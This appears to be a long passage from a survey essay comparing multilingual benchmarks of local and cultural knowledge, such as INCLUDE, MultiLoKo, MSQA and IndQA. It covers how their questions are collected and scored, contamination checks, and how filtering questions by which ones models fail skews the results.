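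*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) shows a flaw in the transfer score. A model that is more certain of its facts will score higher even if it is no better at carrying them between languages. For example, if a model answers each question correctly half the time in every language, its transfer is perfect because the language makes no difference. But when it gets a question right in Hindi, it has only a 50% chance of getting it right in Korean, so its transfer score is 50%.

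Bajpai and colleagues instead put each question to a model ten times in each language. They then fitted a straight line through the origin, with the success rate in the original language on one axis and the success rate in the other languages on the other axis. The slope of this line is the new score, and a slope of 1 means that the model does equally well in all languages. Two OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, both scored about 0.82. On the old transfer score, the larger model had 61 and the smaller one 53.5, because the larger model answered more reliably in the original language.

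### Can a missing article stand in for missing knowledge?

ECLeKTic depends on two assumptions, which Goldman and colleagues state. The first is that if a Wikipedia has an article on a topic, the topic appears several times in the model's training data in that language. This is plausible, because developers tend to use Wikipedia heavily in training. The second is that if a Wikipedia has no article on a topic, the topic hardly appears in the training data in that language. This is much less certain. An archaeologist may have described the Sarwadharma inscription in an English journal, or an English article about King Kertanagara, in whose reign it was made, may mention it. A model that learned the date from either English source would appear to have transferred it from Indonesian, so ECLeKTic would overstate how well models transfer knowledge between languages. The problem grows with time,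 because volunteers have had more than three years to write the missing articles.

To test how much their choice of articles mattered, Goldman and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark from popular pages. For each language, they took the 200 most viewed articles of April 2023 that were missing from at least one of the other Wikipedias, and asked about each topic only in the languages without an article. The eight models ranked in the same order on both versions. Goldman and colleagues take this as support for their assumptions, but both versions treat a missing article as a sign that the model was not trained on text about the topic in that language, so an error in that assumption would affect both.

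*LiveCLKTBench* (2026) checks candidate topics against the model's own knowledge before turning them into questions. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, look for single facts that someone has added to an article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali and that the English article on the same topic lacks. Their test can find local facts that ECLeKTic cannot. For example, ECLeKTic could not use Seoul, because every large Wikipedia has an article on it, but the Korean article will have plenty of facts that the English one leaves out. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) applies a similar filter to claims from 49 languages, discarding those that the English Wikipedia already contains. These last two papers compare only with English, so a fact that is absent from the English article may still be in the German one.

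### What Wikipedia leaves out

Wikipedia is an obvious source for local questions. It exists in every language the two benchmarks cover, its quality is fairly high, and Hupkes and Bogoychev could follow the same procedure in all 31 languages. It also has a lot of local content. Ki and colleagues stress that each language's Wikipedia reflects the community that writes it and is not a translation of another.

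The volunteers in those communities, however, don't necessarily like to write about what other speakers want to know. MultiLoKo partly corrects for this by selecting pages based on readers' visits, but readers can't visit a page that nobody has written. A visit also doesn't show what the reader was looking for. Someone who opened the page on *Fyrvaktarna* may have wanted to know where to watch it, but the question is about a scriptwriter.

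An encyclopedia also covers only certain kinds of knowledge. Uppadhyay and colleagues say that material original to a language can still be "culturally shallow", and give factual questions from Wikipedia as an example. This description is a little harsh for MultiLoKo, since its annotators at least made sure that the topics were local. But a model could know Sweden's scriptwriters and still give bad advice on what to bring to a Swedish dinner party or how to register a birth.

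The 6,000 most visited pages are a tiny part of the French Wikipedia but a much larger part of the Khmer one, so the Khmer list probably includes more topics that few people look up. Visits are also a poorer guide to what a language's speakers look up when many of them read Wikipedia in another language. A Hindi speaker who went to school in English may well look things up in English, and those visits don't count towards the Hindi list. Languages with the thinnest coverage may not appear in such benchmarks at all. ECLeKTic, for example, covers 12 languages, none of them African.

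Some languages are spoken in many countries. Hupkes and Bogoychev did not control for country in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and French, or in German and Dutch, where it matters less. Their Spanish questions probably mix topics from Spain, Mexico, Argentina and elsewhere, so a developer in Lima can't tell from a good Spanish score how much the model knows about Peru.

MultiLoKo's questions come from Wikipedia, as FACTS Parametric's do, so a model has probably seen the facts it is asked about, which makes a wrong answer easier to interpret. But a developer could raise a model's MultiLoKo score by repeating the non-English Wikipedias more often in training, as Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge. They did not consider this a big problem in 2025, because scores were still low. Keeping half the questions secret does not prevent it, since the articles behind them are public. The model would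 learn the facts, so this would not be cheating in the usual sense, but its score would no longer be a good measure of local knowledge that is not in Wikipedia.

The last omission was deliberate. MultiLoKo's annotators had to discard pages on inappropriate or politically sensitive topics. This rule cannot have excluded all politics, because the rating instructions use provincial and national politicians as examples of local topics. But the annotators had to decide what was sensitive, and people in Moscow and Stockholm may judge this very differently, which would make the remaining questions less comparable. The rule has a practical purpose, since a disputed topic often has no single answer that everyone accepts, but it removes topics on which the user's language may matter most. Ki and colleagues gave models two documents, one in English and one in another language, that contradicted each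 other on a name, number or date. The models tended to answer from the document in the language of the question.

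## Questions taken from local exams

Schools, universities, professional bodies and licensing offices regularly write questions about their own country, in its language and with an answer key. Benchmark makers can collect these questions. MMLU took some of its questions from American practice exams, and an exam benchmark for Greece or Korea does the same with that country's exams. Exams also cover practical subjects that a benchmark made from popular Wikipedia pages mostly misses, such as traffic rules, accounting and who may prescribe which drug.

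*EXAMS* (Hardalov, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2020) is an early multilingual set of more than 24,000 high-school exam questions in 16 languages and 24 subjects. M3Exam followed in 2023 with 12,317 questions in nine languages. About 23% of them need a picture, according to *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025), a later exam benchmark with images. GPT-4 did particularly poorly on M3Exam's questions in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

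### Collecting INCLUDE

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, contains 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. To find exams, the team sent a form to student organisations and researchers, who took part without pay. On EPFL's recruiting page, *The INCLUDE Project*, the team asks volunteers to look for school and university exams, language tests and the self-assessment tests in textbooks.

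The contributors found academic exams from middle school to university, professional exams in fields such as law and medicine, and tests for driving, fishing and boating licences. Most were PDFs or web forms. Programs extracted the questions, options and answers, and native speakers checked them against the original documents. They corrected mistakes, dropped questions that relied on an image or table, and added the reading passage where a question needed one. They also recorded the language, subject, level and country. Checking against the originals confirms that the questions and answers were copied accurately, but the correctness of the answers still depends on the examiners.

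Romanou and colleagues produced 118,606 questions this way, about 60% of the total. The rest came from earlier benchmarks, namely EXAMS and single-language sets for Arabic, Chinese, Turkish, Persian and Vietnamese.

### How regional the questions are

Romanou and colleagues also labelled the questions by how much the answer depends on place:

| Label | Share of questions | Typical exams |
|---|---|---|
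| Region-agnostic | 34.4% | Mathematics, physics, anatomy |
| Region-explicit (local law, rules or procedures) | 18.8% | Driving licence, accounting |
| Cultural (a region's own history or culture) | 16.4% | Greek literature, Armenian history |
| Region-implicit (may depend on the region) | 30.4% | World history, marketing |

Each exam has a single label because labelling every question would have cost too much. Even a driving-test question about why tyres grip less in the rain therefore counts as region-explicit. Nearly all science exams were labelled region-agnostic. One exception was qualimetry, the measurement of quality, which post-Soviet countries test according to their own standards.

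By these labels, only about 35% of INCLUDE is clearly regional. Romanou and colleagues labelled exams region-implicit when they suspected that the content varied between countries but could not be sure. If most of that content doesn't vary, nearly two thirds of the benchmark could apply anywhere.

Testing GPT-4o on the full set cost more than $1,000, so Romanou and colleagues drew two subsets, which also have a smaller share of universal material. INCLUDE-base has 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language, of which 500 come from regional subjects and 50 from science and mathematics. INCLUDE-lite has 10,770 questions, with at most 250 per language, all from regional subjects. "Regional" includes the region-implicit exams, so the subsets can still include questions about topics such as marketing theory. Every question in the subsets has four options, because Romanou and colleagues left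 out questions with fewer and removed options from those with more.

### Scores and prompts

In 2024, Romanou and colleagues tested language models on INCLUDE-base, showing them five solved examples before each question. GPT-4o scored highest, at 77.3%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.6%, and Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 43.3%. Guessing would score 25%.

The best models have since reached about 90%. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud published INCLUDE scores of 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 87.5% for GPT-5.2, 86.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85.6% for its own Qwen3.5. Claude Fable 5 later matched Gemini 3 Pro's score. INCLUDE now has nearly the same problem as Global-MMLU. Faulty questions probably account for some of the remaining errors.

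Romanou and colleagues also compared instructions in the local language with instructions in English. GPT-4o scored 77.3% with local instructions and 76.3% with English ones, and most other models' scores also differed by only a point or two. The questions stayed in Greek, Hindi and so on, so the comparison can't show whether a model recalls more about Greece when the question is in English.

Larger differences came mainly from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. When Llama 3.1 70B had to reason step by step, it scored 60.6% with instructions in the local language and about 56% with instructions in English. But the program found no readable answer in 10.9% of responses to the local-language instructions and 17.0% of responses to the English ones, and Romanou and colleagues counted these as wrong. Among the readable answers, about 68% were right with either kind of instruction.

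The limit on response length had a similar effect. When Romanou and colleagues raised it from 50 to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-4o's score rose by 3.1 points on average but by 17.2 in Uzbek. In the languages with the largest gains, GPT-4o had often explained the background first, and the lower limit had cut it off before it named an option. A tester who kept the lower limit could have concluded that GPT-4o knew little about Uzbekistan.

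INCLUDE's best evidence of weak regional knowledge comes from history exams, because some cover a region's own history and others cover history in general. GPT-4o did better on the general exams in every language that had both kinds, except Telugu. This comparison keeps the subject the same but doesn't control for the level of detail, and an exam on Armenian history may well test more obscure facts than one on world history.

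Comparisons across subjects are harder to interpret, since GPT-4o did worst in mathematics and chemistry, where region hardly matters. Romanou and colleagues read 150 of its responses in six languages, taken from its weakest subjects. They attributed 38.6% of the errors to missing regional knowledge and most of the rest to factual mistakes and made-up content. The boundaries between these categories are blurry, but even in this sample, many errors apparently had nothing to do with the region.

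### INCLUDE-2.0

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026), a successor to INCLUDE, has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African. About 78% of the material had not appeared in a benchmark before. Contributors could choose between co-authorship and payment, which started at 50 cents per question.

The new version also separates countries that share a language. A developer in Lima could learn little about a model's knowledge of Peru from MultiLoKo's Spanish score, but can now use 1,213 questions from Peru. Tanzania is still poorly covered. Of the 491 Swahili questions, 482 come from Kenya and nine from Tanzania, although Tanzania's examinations council sets a primary-school exam in Swahili every year.

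This time GPT-5.5 labelled each question individually, using four new categories. Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, while the answer to a region-conditional question, such as what the voting age is, depends on the country. The other two categories cover fixed facts about one region. Region-anchored facts, such as a capital city, are easy to find in English reference works. Region-embedded facts, such as the name of a folk instrument, appear mainly in local sources.

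To check the labels, two people classified 100 of the questions. They agreed with each other on 76, and GPT-5.5 agreed with each of them slightly more often, 79.5% of the time on average. The model was about as consistent as a person, but the categories leave a lot of room for judgment. Both people were AI experts who read the questions in English, so they may not have known how obscure a fact about rural Ghana is.

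The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when the questions were in their original language. Gemma 4 31B scored highest among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | All questions | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
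| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |

Every model did worse on the embedded facts than on the anchored ones, and the four commercial models in the study scored 14.5 points lower on average. A good score on questions about a country's capital and wars is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows the country's folk music. Part of the gap comes from the definition of "embedded", because GPT-5.5 gave that label to facts it rated hard to find in English, and rarely documented facts are hard for models wherever they come from.

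Some of the data looks faulty. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 31.7% of the questions correctly in Galician, not far above guessing, but 45.1% in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo with much less text online. Galician is close to Portuguese, so the model almost certainly understood the questions. The 350 Galician questions may be unusually difficult, but an error in the answer key or the extraction seems more likely.

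### Exam sets for one country

Several countries and regions have their own exam sets, including CMMLU for Chinese, KMMLU for Korean, ArabicMMLU for Arabic and MILU for Indian languages. *EuraGovExam* (2026) uses civil-service exams from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the EU to test models that can process images.

A national set can include subjects that no foreign exam has. *GreekMMLU* (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 21,805 questions in 45 subjects, from primary school to professional exams. Eight subjects are specifically Greek, including Greek literature, Greek traditions and modern Greek. Others, such as law and driving rules, exist everywhere but have different answers in Greece.

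Many of the exams were PDFs, and some of these were scans. Zhang, Konomi and colleagues used Claude models to repair garbled text, but not to write new questions. Native speakers then reviewed the material. In a final check of 5% of the questions in each subject, experts found that about 2% had a wrong answer or another serious fault.

Most models tested by Zhang, Konomi and colleagues scored higher on the Greek subjects than they did overall. GPT-5.2 scored 92.9% on the Greek subjects and 87.8% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.4% and 93.2%. The only models that did worse on the Greek subjects scored below 43% overall. The researchers nevertheless write that the Greek subjects were consistently harder than the others, particularly for general multilingual models.

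This may be because a model can learn a lot of Greek history and mythology from English sources. For example, one of their sample questions asks which deities Greek mythology associates with the arts and letters, and many English books cover the Muses. In INCLUDE-2.0's terms, much of this material is probably anchored rather than embedded, so questions about it can be a poor test of whether a model has learned from Greek sources, even though the subject is Greek.

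Training on Greek text improves scores. Llama-Krikri 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Greek, scored 7 points higher than the original overall and 10 points higher on the Greek subjects.

### Exams in the training data

Companies that collect training data can find the same online exams that volunteers do. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues checked four open models for this with Min-K%++, which examines the probability a model assigns to each next word of a text. If the probabilities are unusually high, the model was probably trained on the text. The method flagged 2% of INCLUDE-base for Aya Expanse 8B, 13% for Qwen2.5 7B, 17% for XGLM 7B and 29% for Llama 3.1 8B.

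The method flagged 25% of the newly collected questions for Llama, although Romanou and colleagues had expected these to be less likely to appear in training data because many came from PDFs and textbooks. These figures are rough, since the threshold for flagging a text came from a dataset made from Wikipedia and may not suit text such as an Armenian biology exam. They also don't measure how many points a model gained from training on the questions.

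Romanou and colleagues released the two subsets first and planned to publish the rest in batches, while Zhang, Konomi and colleagues keep 4,948 questions for a private leaderboard. The sources of the withheld questions may still be online, as with MultiLoKo's hidden half.

### What exams cover and leave out

Experts write most exam questions, and candidates' careers can depend on the answers, so mistakes in an official key are likely to be found. The results can also be directly useful. In 2024, GPT-4o answered only 54.1% of INCLUDE's Greek medical-licence questions correctly, against about 71% of all its Greek questions, which should worry anyone who plans to offer it to Greek doctors. However, rules change, and a model that gives the current speed limit will be marked wrong if the answer key predates the change.

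Much of any curriculum is the same everywhere. Biology, mathematics, physics and chemistry make up more than a fifth of INCLUDE-2.0. A physics question from a Korean exam tests how well a model handles physics in Korean, without translation errors, but it contains nothing about Korea and has no parallel version in English. Zhang and colleagues could not use the national exam sets as they were for questions about local culture in their study of 13 languages. They picked out candidates by hand, then had native speakers keep only those specific to the culture.

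The mix of subjects also differs between languages. On INCLUDE-base, GPT-4o scored 86.2% in Hebrew and 64.8% in Basque, but 500 of the 550 Hebrew questions came from licence tests, and all 500 Basque questions came from professional exams. In Korean, GPT-4o scored 91.6% on social science and about 46% on professional exams. Its Korean average was 69% because the subset has 250 questions of each type, and a different mix would have given a very different score.

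Benchmarks like these can only use multiple-choice exams, so they include fewer questions from countries that examine mainly by essay. They also include fewer questions in languages in which few people take exams. Nigerian universities, for example, teach law and medicine in English, so a collection of Yoruba exams is unlikely to cover much Nigerian law. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions, and many of the exams in some of the smaller languages may be tests of the language itself.

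Exams also reflect what a state or a profession wants people to learn. Negar Foroutan, who worked on both versions of INCLUDE, gave EPFL the example of Alexander the Great burning Persepolis. A Persian account may treat it as an insult to Persian culture, and a Greek one as revenge for Xerxes' invasion of Greece. If an Iranian exam accepts only the first explanation, a model loses a point for giving the second. This scoring is reasonable for a user studying for the exam, but less so for one who wants to know what historians think. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues warn that developers who select models by such scores could spread one authority's view of a disputed event.

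People also ask chatbots about recipes, football and family problems, which few exams cover. The balance among the subjects that exams do cover may not match what people need either. INCLUDE-2.0 has almost three times as many history questions as vocational and licensing exam questions, although many users probably care more about passing their driving test than about history.

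## Questions written by native speakers and experts, or collected from users

Benchmark makers can get questions from speakers of a language to learn what they would ask a model, since Wikipedia's editors and exam boards choose topics for their own purposes. Some collect questions from people who want to know the answer, such as search engine users. Others have native speakers or experts write questions about things they already know and think a model should know too.

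### TyDi QA

Google's *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) is an early set of questions, in 11 languages, that people wrote out of curiosity. Annotators read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article in their own language, then wrote a question that the excerpt didn't answer and that they wanted answered. The question could stray far from the article. For example, someone who read that an apple is a fruit might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of.

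Clark and colleagues collected TyDi QA's questions from people who hadn't seen the answers, because knowing the answer changes how people ask. Writers who have just read a passage, as SQuAD's writers had, tend to reuse its words, so a program can find the answer by matching words. People who don't know the answer use their own words and are often vague. For example, someone who asks what sugar is made from may mean the plant or the chemical formula. In Arabic, TyDi QA's questions shared an average of 0.26 words with the text around the answer, compared with 1.29 for XQuAD, a translation of part of SQuAD.

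For each question, the team searched Wikipedia in the same language and took the top result. An annotator then marked the paragraph that answered the question, or reported that there was none. Annotators found an answer for 76% of the Arabic questions but only 24% of the Swahili ones. Some of the missing answers may have been in another article, and annotators sometimes overlooked an answer. Even so, a benchmark made from Swahili Wikipedia would probably miss much of what Swahili speakers want to know.

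TyDi QA has 204,000 question-answer pairs, but it tests reading comprehension. The model receives the article with the question, so the score is a poor measure of how well the model would answer from memory.

The questions aren't all local either. A Bengali speaker asked what sapodilla, a tropical fruit, tastes like, but a Russian speaker asked how far Uranus is from Earth, and a Finnish speaker asked who invented the days of the week. Hupkes and Bogoychev considered this a drawback, but a mix like this is probably a more realistic sample of what people are curious about than a set with only local questions.

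### NativQA and the questions people type

Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues (2024), in *NativQA*, collected questions that people had already asked a search engine. They asked native speakers in places such as Doha, Dhaka and Istanbul to write 10 to 50 queries on each of 18 topics, including food, religion and immigration. GPT-4 wrote ten similar queries for each one. The team then entered all the queries into Google and saved what appeared under "People also ask", a box of related questions from other users, each with an answer and a link. They also searched for the related queries that Google suggested, and repeated this three to seven times. About 14,400 starting queries led to 155,000 question-answer pairs.

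Annotators rated how reliable the linked websites were, and the team kept about 72,000 pairs. For the test set, annotators also removed questions that were unclear or asked for an opinion, and completed partial answers from the linked page. At first, the team had the resources for this last step in only four of the seven languages. When Hasan and colleagues published the paper in 2025, they had about 64,000 manually annotated pairs. *NativQA Framework* (2025) applies the same procedure to 39 locations in 24 countries and has more than 300,000 pairs.

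The search starts from a city, so the method can separate places that share a language. The Bangla questions from Dhaka and Kolkata form separate groups, and so do the English questions from Dhaka and Doha, where many people use English as a second language.

However, the residents wrote only some of the starting queries. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and Google selected the questions in the box and the pages that answered them. The set therefore leans towards questions already answered on the web, which a model trained on the web is more likely to answer correctly. The method also yields fewer usable pairs in languages with little web content. In the 2024 version, the final set included 10,724 of the 13,688 Bangla pairs from Dhaka but only 572 of the 21,009 Assamese pairs, possibly because few of the Assamese answers came from sites that the annotators trusted.

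*CaLMQA* (2024), a benchmark in 23 languages, takes questions from community websites instead of a search engine. Workers searched sites in their native language for questions specific to their culture and copied them along with the answers users had posted. They were paid $0.65 to $1.33 per question. For some languages, freelance native speakers were hired to provide the questions. The questions in both groups need long answers, so they can't be scored by exact match.

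### How MSQA's questions are made

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released MSQA with Nanjing University and others in July 2026. Its question writers, unlike TyDi QA's, already know the answers and want to find out whether a model does. It has 1,064 questions in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish.

Chen and colleagues gave the writers five rules. Each question must be closely tied to a particular culture and have a single short, factual answer that does not change over time. The fact must date from 2023 or earlier, presumably so that recent models have had a chance to learn it. The question should also help distinguish a model that has detailed knowledge of the culture from one that has knowledge only of its best-known features.

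One of the Malay questions is about the funerals of the Murut Kolor people. It asks how many times mourners strike a gong called the taliwi at the end if the dead person was a man, and how many times if it was a woman. A question like this goes through five stages:

1. The team collects material in the original language. It uses encyclopedias, academic publications, official documents, dictionaries, media and online forums, and websites about folklore.
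2. A native speaker picks out a fact, writes a question about it and links to a source for the answer.
3. One automatic check searches for outside evidence that the answer is right, and another uses a language model to see whether a different answer is possible. Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's own Doubao) also try the question, to show how difficult it is.
4. An inspector checks the wording, the facts and the link to the culture, and looks for one or two more sources.
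5. Native speakers review the question again, including for anything that might offend the group it is about.

If the models in the third stage answer a question correctly too often, a person may rewrite it, replace it or give it an easier label. The labels are easy (common knowledge within the culture), medium (known in a region or community) and hard (obscure facts about history, institutions, language or folklore). Writers could also test their questions on commercial models before submitting them, so they probably discarded some easy ones.

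Most of the "expert quality inspectors" in Chen and colleagues' fourth stage had a university degree, but they weren't specialists in particular local customs, such as Murut funerals. The team preferred degrees in the humanities or social sciences. It also preferred native speakers, but accepted people with an advanced language certificate. A foreigner who has passed the highest Japanese exam can spot an unnatural sentence, but may not know which customs Japanese people take for granted.

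The finished set covers history (261 questions), language and idioms (220), cultural products such as dishes and crafts (208), beliefs (189) and social customs (186). Chen and colleagues describe practical mistakes that a lack of such knowledge could cause, such as a shopping assistant suggesting twelve roses for a Russian birthday, although Russians associate an even number of flowers with funerals. Many of the questions are further from daily life. One is about where and when the first congress of the Tver zemstvo doctors (doctors employed by local government in tsarist Russia) opened (Tver, on 7 June 1871). Few Russians will ever ask a chatbot about this, and Chen and colleagues say they didn't try to match how often people ask about each subject.

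### How MSQA is scored, and the first results

Each model answers every question five times in the question's language. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades each response by checking whether it contains the reference answer. If it doesn't, a second reading classifies it as wrong or declined. A response counts as declined if it is a refusal, expresses uncertainty or gives only background. The main score is SimpleQA's F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

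Declining a question therefore lowers a model's F-score less than answering it wrong. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and the other 60 wrong, its F-score is 40. If it declines 30 of those 60 instead, it is right on 40 of 70 attempts, or 57%, and its F-score rises to 47.

Chen and colleagues tested 21 models. The table shows seven of them, including the top three and the one that came last. All figures are percentages except the F-scores.

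| Model | F-score | Right | Declined | Wrong | Highest F-score in a language | Lowest F-score in a language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | French, 79.7 | Japanese, 52.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | French, 66.5 | Chinese, 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | French, 67.8 | Japanese, 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8 | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | English, 60.5 | Japanese, 34.9 |
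| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | French, 68.9 | Chinese, 11.3 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 44.3 | 43.6 | 3.1 | 53.3 | Portuguese, 56.1 | Japanese, 27.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | French, 34.7 | Japanese, 10.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 11 languages. Its lead over Doubao in Chinese was only 1.1 points. Its largest lead was in Malay, where it scored 70.4 and GPT-5.5 came second with 51.8. The models rank very differently on SimpleQA.

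The ranking below Gemini is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 is third by F-score but sixth by the share of right answers, and it ranks higher by F-score because it declines to answer more often. An analysis of 15 models at an earlier stage of the project put the margin of error for the whole test at about 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between third and sixth place. The margin for a single language is much larger, and would be about nine points with 80 questions in Spanish or Portuguese.

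Claude Opus 4.7 had its lowest score in Chinese (11.3), and it also did badly in Thai (16.9) and Russian (30.8). Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of uneven cultural knowledge, but it's more likely that the model declined most of the questions in these three languages. The previous version, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese, and Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 in Korean, Portuguese and Indonesian. If Opus 4.7 was right on 60% of the Chinese questions it attempted, for example, an F-score of 11.3 would mean it attempted only about one in ten. A developer who saw only the F-score could easily conclude that the model knew almost nothing about China.

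Almost every model did worst in Japanese, but the Japanese questions include more obscure history and beliefs than the others.

People checked Gemini's grading of 600 responses in nine of the languages, all except English and Chinese, and agreed with 98% of the grades. Agreement was lowest in Malay, at 95.5%. Gemini graded its own answers about as accurately as those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so biased grading is an even less likely explanation for its first place.

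Chen and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. When the reported confidence was above 90, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Users would have no reliable way to tell which answers about their own culture to doubt. Giving the models web search results helped only a little. GPT-5.2 and a smaller Doubao model gained four to five points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing.

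### IndQA

OpenAI now considers its MMMLU saturated, because the best models all score close to the top. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a different kind of test, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages about Indian culture and everyday life. The languages include English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation. The ten subject areas include food, law and ethics, literature, religion and sport.

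OpenAI had 261 Indian experts write and review the questions. They include a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who studies the temples of Odisha. The experts wrote about their own region and field, and OpenAI asked for questions that require reasoning as well as knowledge.

Such questions often have no single short answer, so the experts also wrote a rubric for each one, listing what a good answer should contain or avoid and how many points each item is worth. For a question about how a temple in Odisha differs from one in Tamil Nadu, the rubric might give five points for describing the shape of the tower, three for explaining what the main hall is for and two for avoiding a common mix-up between two terms. A response that gets the tower right and avoids the mix-up but leaves out the hall earns seven of the ten points. A model checks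 each item, and the score is the share of all points earned.

A rubric can give credit for a partly right explanation, which exact match can't do. But a rubric score also depends on how fully the model answers. A short answer about temple halls will lose points even if the model has learned the missing details, so the score is harder to interpret as a measure of stored facts.

OpenAI then tested each question on its best models at the time, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some on GPT-5 as well. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably.

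Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation company, lists the first scores, from the launch in November 2025. GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.7%, Grok 4 28.5%, o3 28.1%, GPT-4o 20.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 12.1%. None of these models is current any more, but OpenAI said it would share results for future models.

### What happens when only failed questions are kept

Removing questions that models already answer correctly leaves a benchmark more room to tell strong models apart. IndQA began with a top score of 35%, which leaves far more room than INCLUDE now has. But removing those questions also changes what the scores mean.

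Suppose experts write 100 questions, and model A answers 60 correctly. Model B, from another company, also answers 60 correctly, including 45 that A got right and 15 that A missed. Model C is A's successor and was trained on much of the same data. It answers 68 correctly, including 58 that A got right and 10 that A missed. The benchmark maker then keeps only the 40 questions that A missed.

| Model | Right out of all 100 questions | Right out of the 40 that A failed |
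|---|---|---|
| A, used as the filter | 60 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| B, from another company | 60 (60%) | 15 (37.5%) |
| C, A's successor | 68 (68%) | 10 (25%) |

All three scores fall, and A's falls the most. A and B know equally many answers, but B now scores far higher. C knows more than B but still scores lower, because it shares many of A's mistakes. In practice, A would score a little above zero, since models don't give the same answer every time. OpenAI's rule was also less strict, because a question could stay even if one of the models had answered it well.

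OpenAI acknowledges that the selection could put all its models at a disadvantage against those of other companies. GPT-5 scored 0.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its lead may therefore have been larger on the experts' original questions.

OpenAI wants to use IndQA mainly to track progress within one family of models. This avoids comparisons with other companies' models, but the selection of questions can also distort comparisons within the family. In the example, C scores eight points higher than A on all the questions and 25 points higher on those that remain. The selection could also explain some of the rise from GPT-4o's 20.3% to GPT-5's 34.9%. Comparing two later models that had no part in the selection would be fairer.

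MSQA selected questions less strictly, since people made the final decision about each one. But it checked difficulty with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and ByteDance, and none from Google or Anthropic. This choice of models may explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5. Google's models probably do know more of these facts, since Gemini 3.5 Flash also beat GPT-5.5 on INCLUDE-2.0's exam questions, though only by about two points.

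Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty ones. If two of the original 100 have a wrong reference answer, A will probably be marked wrong on both, even if its answers are correct. Both then stay in, and the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 5%. The reviews by other experts in IndQA and the extra sources in MSQA therefore matter more than they would in an unfiltered set.

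The selection also removes facts that most speakers of the language know, because models usually know them too. GPT-5's score of 34.9% therefore doesn't mean it would answer only a third of an ordinary Indian user's questions well.

### Cost, size and who writes the questions

Among locally sourced benchmarks, those that let speakers decide what to ask are the most likely to cover what a community cares about. IndQA's experts could ask about anything in their field, while MultiLoKo's writers had to base their questions on the passages they received, and INCLUDE's contributors could collect only existing exam questions.

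This freedom takes money and labor. CaLMQA paid up to $1.33 for a question that someone had already posted online, and a new question that several people then check presumably costs much more. MSQA's project leads and reviewers met once or twice a day during writing to discuss difficult cases. IndQA's 261 experts produced an average of fewer than nine questions each.

The resulting sets are small. MultiLoKo has almost 15 times as many questions as MSQA, and INCLUDE-2.0 has more than 200 times as many. MSQA has 80 questions in Spanish, about four per Spanish-speaking country if divided evenly, and none in Arabic, Hindi, Swahili or Turkish.

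With so few writers, the questions depend heavily on who writes them. IndQA's experts all speak English as well as an Indian language, although OpenAI says it started with India because about a billion people there don't use English as their primary language. Journalists, professors and film actors can write excellent questions about temples and cinema, but they may miss topics that a farmer in Odisha might raise, such as crop insurance.

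Even a question everyone finds important may not have one answer for a whole country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) introduces INDICA, a set of 611 questions about everyday customs in India, such as the most common gift for new parents, and compares the answers from different regions. A benchmark that accepts only one answer to these questions would mark a model wrong for giving another region's custom. MSQA reduces this risk by requiring each question to have one objective answer, but this rule probably also excludes many customs that vary from place to place.

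For INDICA, researchers wrote three to eight questions per topic by hand, had GPT-4 write more in the same style, and then reviewed them all. Chen and colleagues plan to expand MSQA similarly, by having models draft questions from local sources and native speakers check them. This would make each question cheaper. But if native speakers only review drafts, the test would leave out any custom that the models never ask about.

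## The case for combining local and parallel questions

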